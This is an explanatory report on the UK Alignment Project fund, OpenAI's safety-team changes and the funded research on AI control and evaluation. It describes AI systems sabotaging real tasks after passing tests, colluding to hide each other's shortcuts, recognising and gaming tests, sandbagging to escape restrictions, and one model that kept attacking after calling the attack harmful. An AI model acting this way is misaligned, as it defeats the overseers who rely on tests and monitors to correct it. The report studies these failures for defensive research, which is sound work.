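Published criticism in February 2026 was fairly mild. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) quoted Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud provider Civo, who welcomed the government's effort but warned against depending too much on foreign technology giants. He argued that safety also depends on where data is stored and who owns the infrastructure. Boost has a commercial interest because Civo competes with AWS and Microsoft for cloud customers.

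Boost's warning is more relevant to national computing policy than to a fund for theoretical and experimental research, which does not decide where the UK keeps its data. It does apply to compute credits, because a research group that builds its experiments on one company's cloud may find it expensive to move when the credits run out. Ministers defended the partnership in general terms. David Lammy called it "invaluable" to the UK's safety work, but none of the ministers' statements that Capacity reported addressed Boost's point.

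At the launch, Transformer wrote that the fund's original sum "pales in comparison" to ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Even after the new pledges, the fund's total was less than half of that programme's £59 million budget, and OpenAI's share was less than a tenth of that budget. OpenAI's $7.5 million would cover less than three days of spending at a company that spent only $1 billion a year. OpenAI wrote that it invests heavily in its own alignment research but gave no figure, so the grant cannot be compared with that spending.

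The small size of a grant limits a company's influence over the field as a whole, but not over a researcher whose salary depends on the grant. The company also gets good publicity for little money. The UK government named OpenAI and Microsoft in the headline of its press release, though nobody had disclosed how much Microsoft gave. A company that wants good publicity can still fund good research, and OpenAI's argument for the grant, that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe, does not depend on its motives. Critics who want companies to give more have little reason to object to the funding, provided the researchers are free to use it as they see fit.

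### Changes to OpenAI's own safety teams

The grant came at an awkward time for OpenAI. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had recently broken up the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Joshua Achiam, the team's leader, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, dates this to February 2026, the month of the grant. The timing could give the impression that OpenAI was paying outsiders to do work it had stopped doing itself.

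The reports do not support that conclusion. OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Data Phoenix reports that the team helped explain that mission to employees and the public, and that OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation. OpenAI also said the staff were still doing similar work. The "alignment" in the team's name referred mainly to the company's mission, whereas the Alignment Project pays for research on the behaviour of AI systems. 吕 gives the change more weight, reporting that Achiam lost the power to review new products before release. Platformer described a much smaller role, and the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

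Two years earlier, OpenAI had closed its superalignment team, which did technical alignment research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reported that the team's remaining members joined other research groups. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) that, by his estimate, only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. He described people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated departure.

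In July 2026, after the grant, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who went from vice-president of research to vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader. Achiam announced the same month that he was leaving too. He gave no specific reason, but said that it now seemed possible to pursue OpenAI's mission outside the frontier labs. Irving had written something similar in May.

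In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and told The Next Web that leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, pointed out that neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks. They disagree over whether this still amounts to a Preparedness team.

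According to Calcalist, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". This argument has some merit, because safety staff who work alongside the people training a model can influence it earlier. But they may also find it harder to object when their manager is also responsible for research progress.

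Glaese, who argued for independent research when OpenAI made the grant, now oversees the OpenAI teams most likely to use the grantees' results.

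## February 2026: what the funded projects set out to do

AISI says the 60 projects that won grants in February 2026 draw on mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. It described three in its announcement, and CIFAR and several universities and institutes described their own. The table below lists ten of these projects.

| Project | Researchers | Country | Field |
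|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | LawZero | Canada | Machine learning |
| Mechanism and information design | Dirk Bergemann (Yale), Stephen Morris (MIT) and colleagues | US | Economics |
| Precision optimisation and symmetry breaking | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | US | Physics, learning theory |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Ben Van Roy (Stanford) | US | Learning theory |
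| (Mis)aligned Preferences | John Duchi, Ramesh Johari and Ben Van Roy (Stanford) | US | Statistics |
| Game-theoretic safety guarantees | Zhijing Jin (Toronto) | Canada | Game theory |
| Fine-tuning against resistant behaviours | Linglong Kong (Alberta) | Canada | Statistics |
| Simulated physics data as a benchmark | Yonatan Kahn (Toronto) | Canada | Physics, learning theory |
| Rare event risks for language models | Bei Jiang (Alberta) | Canada | Statistics |
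| Test awareness | Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping (ELLIS Institute Tübingen) | Germany | Machine learning |

These ten projects show the range of subjects but are not a representative sample. They come from only three of the eight countries, and half are Canadian, partly because CIFAR publicised every project it paid for. Nine are based at universities or research institutes, and the tenth is at LawZero, a non-profit. None is based at a company, though the fund also offered investment to companies.

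None of the ten is mainly about debate, which featured heavily in AISI's research agenda, or about cryptography or computational complexity, two of the topics OpenAI picked out when it announced its grant. The other 50 may well include those subjects. Still, the fund seems to have paid for a fair amount of the "uncorrelated" work OpenAI said it wanted, since several of the ten start from ideas that did not come out of an AI lab. Others are closer to what the labs already do. For instance, one grant helped pay for *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a paper on a training stage between general pretraining and the final shaping of a model's behaviour.

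### Scientist AI

Most AI companies are trying to build agents, which are systems that pursue goals by taking actions. LawZero wants to build a powerful system, called Scientist AI, that is not an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the original research plan, identifies three properties of agents: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness. Scientist AI would have intelligence and as little as possible of the other two. It would only estimate how likely statements are to be true, and it would always output its best estimate, so it could not choose an answer for its effects.

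Under the plan, such a system could speed up science, help researchers build more capable AI safely, or act as a guardrail on other AI systems. As a guardrail, it would check an agent's proposed actions before the agent carried them out. For example, if the agent proposed installing a software patch, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the patch would cause harm, and other software would block the patch if that probability was above a limit people had chosen. This is a form of AI control over the agent, and the alignment question is whether people can trust Scientist AI to make the estimates.

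The grant covers two parts of the design. One is "contextualization", which tracks where web data comes from and how trustworthy it is. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The system would record that the company made this statement on a particular date and treat the product's safety as a separate question. If 80% of companies with safe products and 60% of companies with unsafe products say their products are safe, the statement should raise a 50% estimate that the product is safe to only about 57%. A model that learns by imitating the company's press releases would instead learn to write that the product is safe.

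Contextualization might also stop the model from imitating the threats, flattery and lies that are common on the web. If the system records a threat as a fact about what somebody wrote, it can learn how people behave without learning to behave that way itself.

The other part is a pair of components that communicate in ordinary language. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) calls them the Explainer and the Predictor. The Explainer proposes hypotheses, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are and what would follow from them. In the patch example, the Explainer might propose that the patch changes the format of a database. If the Predictor gives this hypothesis a 20% chance, and estimates a 70% chance that the patch would break the service if the hypothesis is true and 5% if it is false, the overall risk is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 18%. A real answer would average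 over many such hypotheses. An engineer who thought 18% was too high could check whether the patch does change the database format.

The Predictor's training must not reward it for the effects of its answers. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause customers to withdraw their money, which makes the forecast come true. A system rewarded whenever its published forecasts proved accurate might learn to make such self-fulfilling forecasts. LawZero proposes what it calls consequence-invariant training, in which the data and the system's starting assumptions determine each answer, regardless of the effects it might have.

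In June 2026, some months after the award, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* listed the requirements for contextualization but still gave no completed algorithm. Writing one looks hard, because many web pages do not say where their claims come from, and a program that could reliably trace and weigh those claims would already need much of the judgement that Scientist AI is supposed to have. The Explainer's hypotheses may also omit the most important consideration. If the Explainer had not suggested the database problem, the Predictor might have put the risk at 5% instead of 18%, and the written reasoning would not have shown an inspector what was missing.

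People could also use the Predictor to build an agent, even though it has no goals of its own. A developer could write a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to make a company money and carries out the answer. Scientist AI would supply the agent's intelligence. A further problem is that, as a guardrail, the system must predict the effects of plans made by agents that may be as capable as it is.

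### Predicting where training will end up

Silverstein and Ganguli, both at Stanford, want to make the result of training easier to predict. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its "loss", which measures how badly it does on the training data. The usual methods are forms of gradient descent. At each step, the program works out how steeply the loss rises or falls as each parameter changes, then moves the parameter a little way downhill:

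new value = old value − step size × slope

If the slope is 4 and the step size is 0.1, the parameter decreases by 0.4. The loss is like a landscape with many valleys. Gradient descent slows down as the ground levels out and settles in one of them. The starting point, the order of the training data and the step size affect which valley it reaches. Models in different valleys can have the same loss but behave differently in situations the training data did not cover.

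Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), which G. Bruno De Luca and Silverstein developed, treats the parameters as the position of a particle moving over this landscape without friction. The particle slows down as the loss falls, so it spends more time where the loss is low, unlike an ordinary ball in a frictionless bowl, which moves fastest at the bottom. The particle cannot get stuck in a valley where the loss is above a chosen target, because conservation of energy keeps it moving.

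The same law makes it possible to calculate where the particle is likely to be. In a simple version, the energy is

E = |m|² × (L − L₀)^k

where m is the particle's momentum, L is the loss at its current position, L₀ is the target loss and k is a positive number that the user sets. E stays constant, so as L approaches L₀ the momentum has to grow. (It can grow while the particle slows down because momentum here is not simply mass times velocity.) If the model has N parameters, the range of possible momenta at a given point grows as |m| to the power N. If the motion is chaotic enough to explore everything the energy allows, the probability of finding the particle near a particular set of parameters θ is therefore

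p(θ) ∝ 1 / (L(θ) − L₀)^(kN/2)

In a model with ten parameters, setting k to 1 makes the exponent 5. Suppose one valley has a loss 0.2 above the target, and another, eight times smaller, has a loss 0.1 above it. Halving the gap makes each point in the smaller valley 2⁵, or 32, times as likely. Because that valley is eight times smaller, the particle is four times as likely to be there overall, an 80% chance against 20% for the larger valley. There is no comparable calculation for gradient descent, which would go to whichever valley its starting point led to.

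In *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning*, De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein (2023) compared ECD with the popular optimisers SGD, Adam and AdamW on a wide range of problems. ECD matched or beat the best of them on each task, though the researchers identified limitations in their analysis. The new project will test ECD at a larger scale and check whether its predictability gives developers any real control. AISI hopes ECD could steer training towards more complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones.

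The project will also test a change to attention, the part of a language model that determines which words bear on which others. Attention compares two lists of numbers by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. If both lists rotate by the same angle, the sum stays the same. In frictionless motion, a symmetry like this produces a conserved quantity, much as a spinning planet keeps its angular momentum. This is a problem for ECD because a particle with extra conserved quantities cannot reach every state its energy would allow, so the formula may be wrong. The change is probably the symmetry breaking in the project's title. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026), a paper Silverstein worked on, covers the same subject and came out a month before the awards.

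The formula is much harder to use on a real model than on one with ten parameters. With a billion parameters and k still at 1, the exponent is 500 million, so a difference of one part in 100 million in the gap to the target loss changes the odds about 150-fold. The sizes of the valleys vary just as widely, and nobody knows how to measure them in a frontier model. A large training run may also be too short for the particle to explore the landscape properly.

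The formula also includes only the loss, with no term for alignment. If an aligned model and a misaligned one have the same loss, ECD will favour whichever occupies more of the landscape, and simple solutions often occupy more. The researchers would have to change the loss or the energy to make aligned solutions more likely, which requires some way to measure alignment. ECD could offer a way to calculate how such a change would affect the outcome.

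### Two simpler models of training

Yonatan Kahn, at the University of Toronto, also uses physics to study training, but mainly as a source of data. Developers rely on scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as it gets more data, parameters or computing power. Under a typical law, ten times the data might reduce the loss by 20%. Nobody fully understands what determines this number, partly because nobody knows the structure of text from the web. Theorists often study very simple artificial data instead, and their results may not apply to real text.

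Simulated particle collisions are somewhere in between, because they are complicated but physicists wrote the simulator and know every quantity that went into it. Kahn could change the mass of a particle in the simulation, train a network on the results and check whether the mass can be recovered from the network's internal activations. If so, the network has probably learned something about the cause of the data. Otherwise, it may be relying on a shortcut that happens to give the right answers, which matters for alignment because a shortcut can fail when circumstances change. Brooks reports that Kahn also hopes to use the data to test how models generalise and scale.

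Findings about collisions may not apply to language, which has no simulator to check against. Kahn's data could still rule out bad theories, because an explanation of scaling laws that fails on data with a known structure is unlikely to hold for text from the web.

Ben Van Roy at Stanford wants to develop a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned AI system that poses a catastrophic risk. In *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), he described a simple form of the problem to students using the story of King Midas, who asked a genie to turn everything he touched to gold and lost his food, water and daughter. The genie did exactly what Midas asked, but Midas had specified his preferences badly. Researchers call the equivalent in AI systems reward hacking.

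A useful model would have to explain when this is catastrophic and when it is only a nuisance. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus a random error, and a developer keeps only the answers with the highest scores. If quality and error both follow a bell curve with the same spread, half of the extra score reflects real quality, so an answer that scores four points above average is on average two points better. But if very large errors are much more common than very high quality, nearly all of the extra score at the top is error, and keeping only answers with even higher scores stops improving quality. Van Roy's project must also cover how a system comes to cause harm on a large scale, because a poor answer is not the same as a dangerous one. A developer may learn less about any one training process from a model that covers many.

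### Learning what people want and correcting mistakes

Developers often train models on people's choices between two answers. Duchi, Johari and Van Roy are studying what data would be enough for AI agents to reflect honest human preferences, according to Stanford MS&E. The choices alone can be ambiguous. If 60% of raters choose answer A over answer B, everyone may find A slightly better and choose it six times out of ten, or 60% may strongly prefer A while the other 40% strongly prefer B. Giving everyone A would be fine in the first case but would serve 40% of people badly in the second.

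The developer might find out which case is true by asking 100 people the same question several times, but not by asking 10,000 more people once each. In the second case, each person would keep giving the same answer. People may remember their earlier answers, so researchers would probably need different questions on the same point. Results like this could be cheap for developers to adopt, since they already pay for ratings and would only have to collect them differently. Better data would not help, however, with questions where people do not know what is good for them or cannot tell a correct answer from a persuasive one.

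Linglong Kong, at the University of Alberta, is studying what to do when a model already in use starts behaving badly. For example, a model might find ways to cheat at its tasks, or appear to follow its purpose while departing from it. Kong calls such failures emergent misalignment, though other researchers more often use the term for bad behaviour that spreads after a model is trained on a narrow task. Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where Kong is a fellow, says he will test whether developers can fix these failures with "online fine-tuning", which means further training as problems arise.

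The project's title refers to "sample-efficient" correction, meaning correction from few examples, which may be all the developer has. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 conversations and the developer needs 500 examples to train it away, the model will have about 5 million conversations before the developer has enough, even if monitors catch every case. Kong plans to develop a statistical framework that could establish whether corrective training is a trustworthy safety mechanism or whether more fundamental safeguards are needed.

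A negative result could be more useful than a positive one. OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment depends on learning from problems as they appear, and the case for it would be much weaker if some behaviours resisted correction. A positive result would need careful interpretation, because a developer can only train on failures that somebody has noticed. After enough corrections, the rate of detected failures would fall whether the model had stopped misbehaving or was misbehaving in ways that the monitors missed.

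### Incentives for AI systems

Bergemann and Morris approach AI systems through two fields of economics, mechanism design and information design. Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules so that people who pursue their own interests still produce a good result. For example, in a sealed auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, nobody gains by bidding less than the item is worth to them. Information design is the study of what each participant should know when the rules are fixed. AISI had already asked in its research agenda whether their earlier work, on mechanisms that still function when the designer knows little about the participants, could help with AI.

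One part of the project models how an AI system adapts to its user's preferences over time. An assistant that learns its user ignores warnings may stop giving them, which is convenient for the user but means they could miss an important one. The other part is about "memory design". Developers, unlike employers, can deliberately make the agent working for them forget things.

Forgetting can change an agent's incentives. For example, a developer might give a misaligned agent nine tests, then one real task. The agent gains 10 points if it sabotages the real task. If it attempts sabotage in a test, the developer catches it and it loses 5 points. An agent that remembers the earlier tasks, and knows that the real one comes after nine tests, can behave perfectly in the tests and then sabotage the real task.

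Now the developer erases the agent's memory after each task and makes the tests look exactly like real tasks. The agent knows only that the current task has a 90% chance of being a test. Sabotage would gain it 10 points one time in ten and lose it 5 points the other nine times, an average loss of 3.5 points, so it does better by behaving well. The developer could use somewhat fewer tests, since with these numbers sabotage stops being worthwhile once tests make up more than two-thirds of the tasks.

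But an agent without memory cannot learn from its mistakes or keep track of a long project, so the developer gives up some usefulness for safety. AISI says that the project aims to build a more systematic framework for this kind of trade-off. The example also assumes that the agent weighs its gains and losses consistently, which current models may not do. For example, it is hard to say what payoffs would explain why Mythos 5 kept attacking after it had called the attack harmful.

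Zhijing Jin, at the University of Toronto, is using game theory to look for provable guarantees for settings where several AI agents work together without people. For example, two agents reviewing each other's code could each report the other's shortcuts or ignore them. Suppose each earns 2 points if neither reports and 1 point if both do. If only one reports, it earns 3 points and the other gets nothing. In a single encounter, each agent earns more by reporting, regardless of what the other does, so the review works as intended.

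If the same two agents keep meeting, they may do better by colluding to stay silent. Suppose that once either agent reports the other, both do so in every later round. The agent that reports first gains one point in that round but loses one point in each later round. It therefore does no worse by staying silent if the chance of another round is 50% or more. A developer could prevent this kind of collusion by drawing each pair at random from a large pool, so that two agents rarely meet twice.

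The guarantee would be only as reliable as its assumptions about what the agents want. It might also fail if the agents are copies of one model, as they often are in practice. Copies tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so they could all stay quiet even if they didn't expect to meet again. Game theorists usually treat players' decisions as independent, but a guarantee for AI agents could not assume this.

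### How many tests it takes to rule out a rare failure

Bei Jiang, at the University of Alberta, is studying failures too rare to show up in ordinary testing. They include jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and subtle breaches of safety rules. A popular model may handle 10 million conversations a day, so a one-in-a-million failure would happen about ten times a day.

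If a model fails each test with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To find an upper limit on p with 95% confidence, a tester sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for p. For small p, the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a model passes 3,000 tests with no failures, its failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures, or about 4.7 million if the model fails one.

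Three million tests may be affordable if each is a short automated question, but they would cost far too much if each were a long task for an agent or if a person had to check the results. Engineers and statisticians in other fields have several standard statistical tools for rare events. According to Brooks, Jiang will use such tools, which researchers seldom apply to language models.

One is importance sampling, in which the tester concentrates on dangerous cases and then corrects for how rare they are. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a request for dangerous information, and the model complies with one such request in 100. The overall failure rate is then one in a million. Testing 10,000 dangerous requests would produce about 100 failures, which is enough for a decent estimate. It would take about 100 million ordinary conversations to produce as many.

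Another tool, called splitting, breaks a rare event into stages that are less rare. If a disaster requires six steps, and each has a one-in-ten chance of following the previous one, the overall probability is again one in a million. A tester can run 1,000 trials of each step, starting every trial from a point where the previous step has already happened. From these 6,000 trials, the tester could estimate the overall probability with a standard error of roughly 23% of the true value. Direct testing would need about 18 million trials for the same precision.

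Both tools depend on the tester knowing something about how failures happen. Importance sampling will miss a failure that comes from a harmless-looking request about cookery, and the tester still needs the three million clean tests to show that such failures are rarer than one in a million. Splitting works only if the tester can recognise when a model is partway to a failure. A failure rate is also a poor guide to the risk from people looking for a jailbreak, because once they find one they can use it as often as they like. Jiang's methods seem best suited to comparing models on known kinds of failure, or to checking whether an update has made a model worse. According to CIFAR's announcement, developers currently cannot do either for very rare failures.

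### Models that can tell when they are being tested

All of these calculations are valid only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping, in Tübingen, are studying what happens when it doesn't. They call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "test awareness".

Test awareness can badly mislead a tester who applies the 3/n rule. A model might misbehave in 1% of real tasks but recognise 99% of tests and never misbehave in those. In 3,000 tests, it would misbehave 0.3 times on average, so it would have about a 74% chance of a perfect record. The tester would then conclude that the failure rate was probably below 0.1%, when it is really 1%. Test awareness would also undermine the memory example, since an agent with no memory could still recognise a test from its contents.

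The ELLIS Institute (2026) says the team will publish its results as open source, including benchmarks, probing methods, code for steering models and training recipes for "model organisms". A probe is a simple program that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activations, such as one that appears when the model recognises a test. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs. If researchers found the pattern for recognising a test, they could suppress it and see whether the model behaved worse when it no longer recognised the test.

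A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a bad trait, as biologists might breed mice with a disease. The researchers know that the model misbehaves when it isn't being tested, so they can check whether their methods reveal it. But a trait they have trained in may be easier to find and remove than one that arose on its own in a frontier model. A probe might also respond to something that is just common in tests, such as tidy formatting or made-up company names. Suppressing that pattern would change how the model processes the text but leave its test awareness intact.

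The team lists safety in AI research and development as one area. If companies use AI systems to help align later ones, a system that deliberately did poor work only when it thought nobody was checking would be especially hard to catch.

The ELLIS grant is larger and longer than people might have expected from AISI's application documents. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is paying for five researchers to work full time for two years, although AISI had recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly. If the grant was within the fund's usual limit of £1 million, it came to at most £100,000 per researcher per year. The institute announced it on 10 February, ten days before ministers announced the 60 awards, so at least one team could start recruiting before the summit.

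## March to December 2026: what funded researchers have published

The Alignment Project awarded grants to 60 projects in February 2026. By early December, at least two papers had credited it by name, both published in September, about six months after most projects could have started. One tests a training method that OpenAI and Anthropic have both studied, and the other is economic theory.

### Midtraining under stress

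Developers usually shape a model's behaviour late in training, by showing it good examples or rewarding good behaviour. The examples cannot cover every situation, and more than one motive may explain them. If a model has only seen honesty in cases where honesty was also advantageous, it may have learned either to be honest or to do whatever is advantageous.

Alignment midtraining is meant to fix both problems. After general pretraining, but before the model learns to act as an assistant, the developer trains it on many documents about how it should behave. The developer hopes the model will interpret later examples in light of those documents and behave well in situations the examples don't cover.

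*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* tested the method on open models with up to 110 billion parameters, using up to a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of midtraining. The six researchers, five of them at Arcadia Impact, invented a world in which the model is a clerk who assigns crews to trading voyages, so that it could not rely on what it had read about the real world.

The clerk can follow either a charter or a profit principle. The charter gives each voyage to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year and has further rules for ties, but none of its rules concern price. The profit principle is to choose the cheapest crew.

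Suppose two qualified crews bid for a voyage. The first has made two voyages this year and asks for 150 coins, while the second has made eight and asks for 100. A clerk following the charter would choose the first crew, while one seeking profit would choose the second. If the first crew asked for 90 coins instead, either clerk would choose it, so the choice would no longer show which principle the clerk was following. By changing the prices, the researchers could produce as many ambiguous or unambiguous examples as they needed.

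They midtrained one copy of the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, and another on documents about clerks who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same 8,192 ambiguous examples. When following the charter conflicted with maximising profit, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. Because the fine-tuning examples were identical, the difference came from the midtraining documents, which are meant to shape what a model learns from fine-tuning.

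The effect weakened when the researchers replaced just 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite principle. The charter-trained copy then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit-trained copy chose profit 46% of the time. The paper gives both 45,000 and 80,000 tokens as the size of the conflicting data. Even the larger figure is about one token for every 2,400 tokens of midtraining.

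This is less surprising than the token counts make it seem. The ambiguous examples contain no evidence about which principle is right, so all the evidence in the fine-tuning came from those 164 examples, which favoured maximising profit. A clerk who maximised profit would get all 8,192 examples right, while one who followed the charter would get those 164 wrong. But one-sided evidence can't be the whole explanation, because both motivations still weakened when the researchers used a balanced mixture, with 10% of examples favouring each principle and the rest ambiguous.

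A developer would want midtraining to remain effective despite a few bad examples, because real training data contains mistakes, such as tasks where cheating earns a reward. A developer would also want to notice when midtraining had failed, and the results on this are more worrying. In conversation, the charter-trained copies with and without the conflicting examples showed knowledge of the charter, and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit, at about the same rates. Mythos 5 showed a similar gap between answers and actions in AISI's simulations, although the cause may have been different.

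The conflicting examples also made the model more sensitive to price. As the charter's crew became more expensive relative to the cheapest one, the model chose it much less often with these examples, but kept choosing it without them. A test with only small incentives to deviate could therefore make such a model look safer than it is.

#### Rules the model never practised

The researchers also tested whether midtraining could teach rules that the fine-tuning examples left out. They included all seven of the charter's clauses in the midtraining documents but only five in the fine-tuning, this time using examples that all favoured the charter. The model learned those five clauses fully even without charter midtraining.

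Midtraining improved compliance with the other two clauses, but not reliably. It raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of following them from 19% to 53%, and that of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced worked examples of the two clauses in the midtraining documents with descriptions of the same length. This drop matters because developers may be unable to demonstrate the behaviour they most want from a very capable system.

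The result was worse in a second setting, which used "Python 4", a version of the programming language that the researchers invented. In Python 4, every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". Fine-tuning on four of its rules made the midtrained models use the other four less often at every model size tested, which the researchers had not expected.

The effect also depended on the fine-tuning method. With another Gemma model, the researchers compared learning from examples with reinforcement learning (training by reward). After fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, charter midtraining raised charter-following by 34 percentage points over a control model. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only eight points, and both models tended to choose profit. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter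 word for word but still made the profitable choice. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

These results bear mainly on the agenda's question of how to design systems that do not attempt harmful actions. They suggest that midtraining can support good later training but cannot make up for gaps or mistakes in it. They also show that asking a model about its principles is a poor way to decide how closely to watch it, which is of practical use in AI control.

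The researchers ran most conditions only once, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences. Their assistant training used about a tenth as many tokens as the full public recipe they followed and left out its later stages. They expected frontier labs to have better midtraining methods than the public ones they copied. The 2% result is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, but it does not establish 2% as a threshold for commercial models.

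### How this fits with the labs' own findings

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* summarises the different conclusions that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached about midtraining earlier in the year. In March, Korbak and other OpenAI researchers reported that the effects tended to disappear after they trained models to reason, and that midtraining brought no clear improvement in more realistic tests of chat and agents. In May, Kutasov and other Anthropic researchers found that midtraining on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, improved its behaviour in agent tests unlike its training, and that the improvement could last through later reinforcement learning.

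Both findings could be right. In the trading experiments, midtraining worked well when later examples agreed with it or were ambiguous, and badly when some of them conflicted with it. Anthropic's later training may have conflicted less with its documents than OpenAI's did. But the companies also used different models, documents and tests, any of which could explain the difference. Nobody has yet published a comparison of frontier models that differ only in their later training.

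Other results from 2026 were also mixed. Cho and colleagues found that midtraining on a constitution helped in several settings, but less when a model had to resist pressure. O'Brien and colleagues found that midtraining could influence what a model learned from later training, but the effect varied with the training setup and with cues in the context.

The funded researchers criticised a method that two of the fund's corporate backers had studied and that, by the researchers' account, is attracting growing investment. They also called for developers to test it more openly. This is some evidence that grantees are free to publish unwelcome results, but it is a fairly easy test of that freedom because OpenAI had published its own doubts six months earlier. A finding that a backer disputed would be stronger evidence of the researchers' independence.

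### Rules for agents with unknown aims and abilities

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study what incentives would make a model behave well, rather than what happens inside it. They assume that the developer doesn't know the model's preferences or capabilities. The developer tests the model, then sets rewards or restrictions based on the results.

The theory relies on the fact that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one. A model that can write a working cyberattack can fail a hacking test on purpose, but a model without the skill can't pass. The incentives therefore have to make the agent both honest in the test and obedient afterwards. In particular, they have to deter it from pretending to be weak, gaining more freedom, and then using its hidden abilities dangerously.

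Bergemann and colleagues prove that a developer needs to consider only arrangements in which honesty and obedience are in the agent's own interest, because these can produce any outcome that more complicated arrangements can. They also give an exact condition for when incentives can bring about a given behaviour, if the rewards depend on the agent's test results and actions but not on the true state of the world.

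Suppose a developer wants a coding agent to install safe software patches and hold back unsafe ones, but only the agent can tell which are safe. The developer can penalise installing, but the penalty has to be the same for safe and unsafe patches. Suppose also that holding back is worth nothing to the agent, installing a safe patch is worth 5 points, and installing an unsafe one is worth 3. A penalty of 4 works, because the agent then gains 1 point by installing a safe patch and loses 1 by installing an unsafe one.

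If the agent gets 3 points for a safe patch and 5 for an unsafe one, no penalty works. Any penalty large enough to stop the unsafe installations also stops the safe ones. In this two-patch example, the condition is

value of installing when safe + value of holding back when unsafe ≥ value of holding back when safe + value of installing when unsafe

The first agent satisfies this because 5 + 0 is at least 0 + 3, but the second does not, since 3 + 0 is less than 0 + 5. With more than two situations, the same kind of inequality must hold for every way of passing the prescribed actions round a loop of situations. A similar condition applies to the claims an agent makes during testing, but covers only the claims it could back up. For finite problems, a computer can check any fixed policy in polynomial time, but finding the best policy is harder.

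#### When testing is useless

The most practical result concerns sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. In the model, the right action is a number that depends on the circumstances, and the agent prefers a number that differs from it by some bias. If the right number is 10 and the bias is 2, the agent picks 12. The human's loss is the square of the error, here 4. Forbidding anything above 11 would reduce the loss to 1. But if the right number were 15, the same limit would cause a loss of 16, whereas an unrestricted agent would pick 17, for a loss of only 4.

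Bergemann and colleagues study how the developer should set such limits after a test, in cases where bias rises or falls steadily with ability. If more capable models are less biased, the developer can do as well as if it knew each model's ability and bias exactly. Models that do well in the test get more freedom, so they have no incentive to hide their ability.

If more capable models are more biased, testing is futile. The developer would like to restrict strong models more, but those models can avoid this by appearing weak. The developer's best option is to set the same limits for every model.

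This is a problem for safety policies that tighten restrictions when a model scores highly on a test of dangerous abilities, because such policies can reward a model for scoring low. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models did worse on purpose after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. They add that this can happen even if a model doesn't understand the situation, since repeated training can favour whatever behaviour escapes correction. The theory assumes, though, that a model can hide an ability without leaving any trace, so a developer who can reliably detect sandbagging would be better off than the theorem suggests.

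#### A weak monitor for a strong agent

Another of the paper's examples is about scalable oversight. A weak monitor, which may itself be biased, chooses the rewards for a stronger agent. The monitor does not know the right action but can see how the agent is biased, for instance by reading its chain of thought. Bergemann and colleagues show how to design a set of rewards for the monitor to choose from so that the agent takes the action the human prefers, however either system is biased. The developer does not need to know the monitor's bias.

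The result depends on the monitor being able to observe the strong agent's bias. AISI warned in December that models were becoming harder to monitor, which makes this assumption less safe than it was. The construction also requires that the developer can set rewards precisely and that the agent responds to them as the theory describes.

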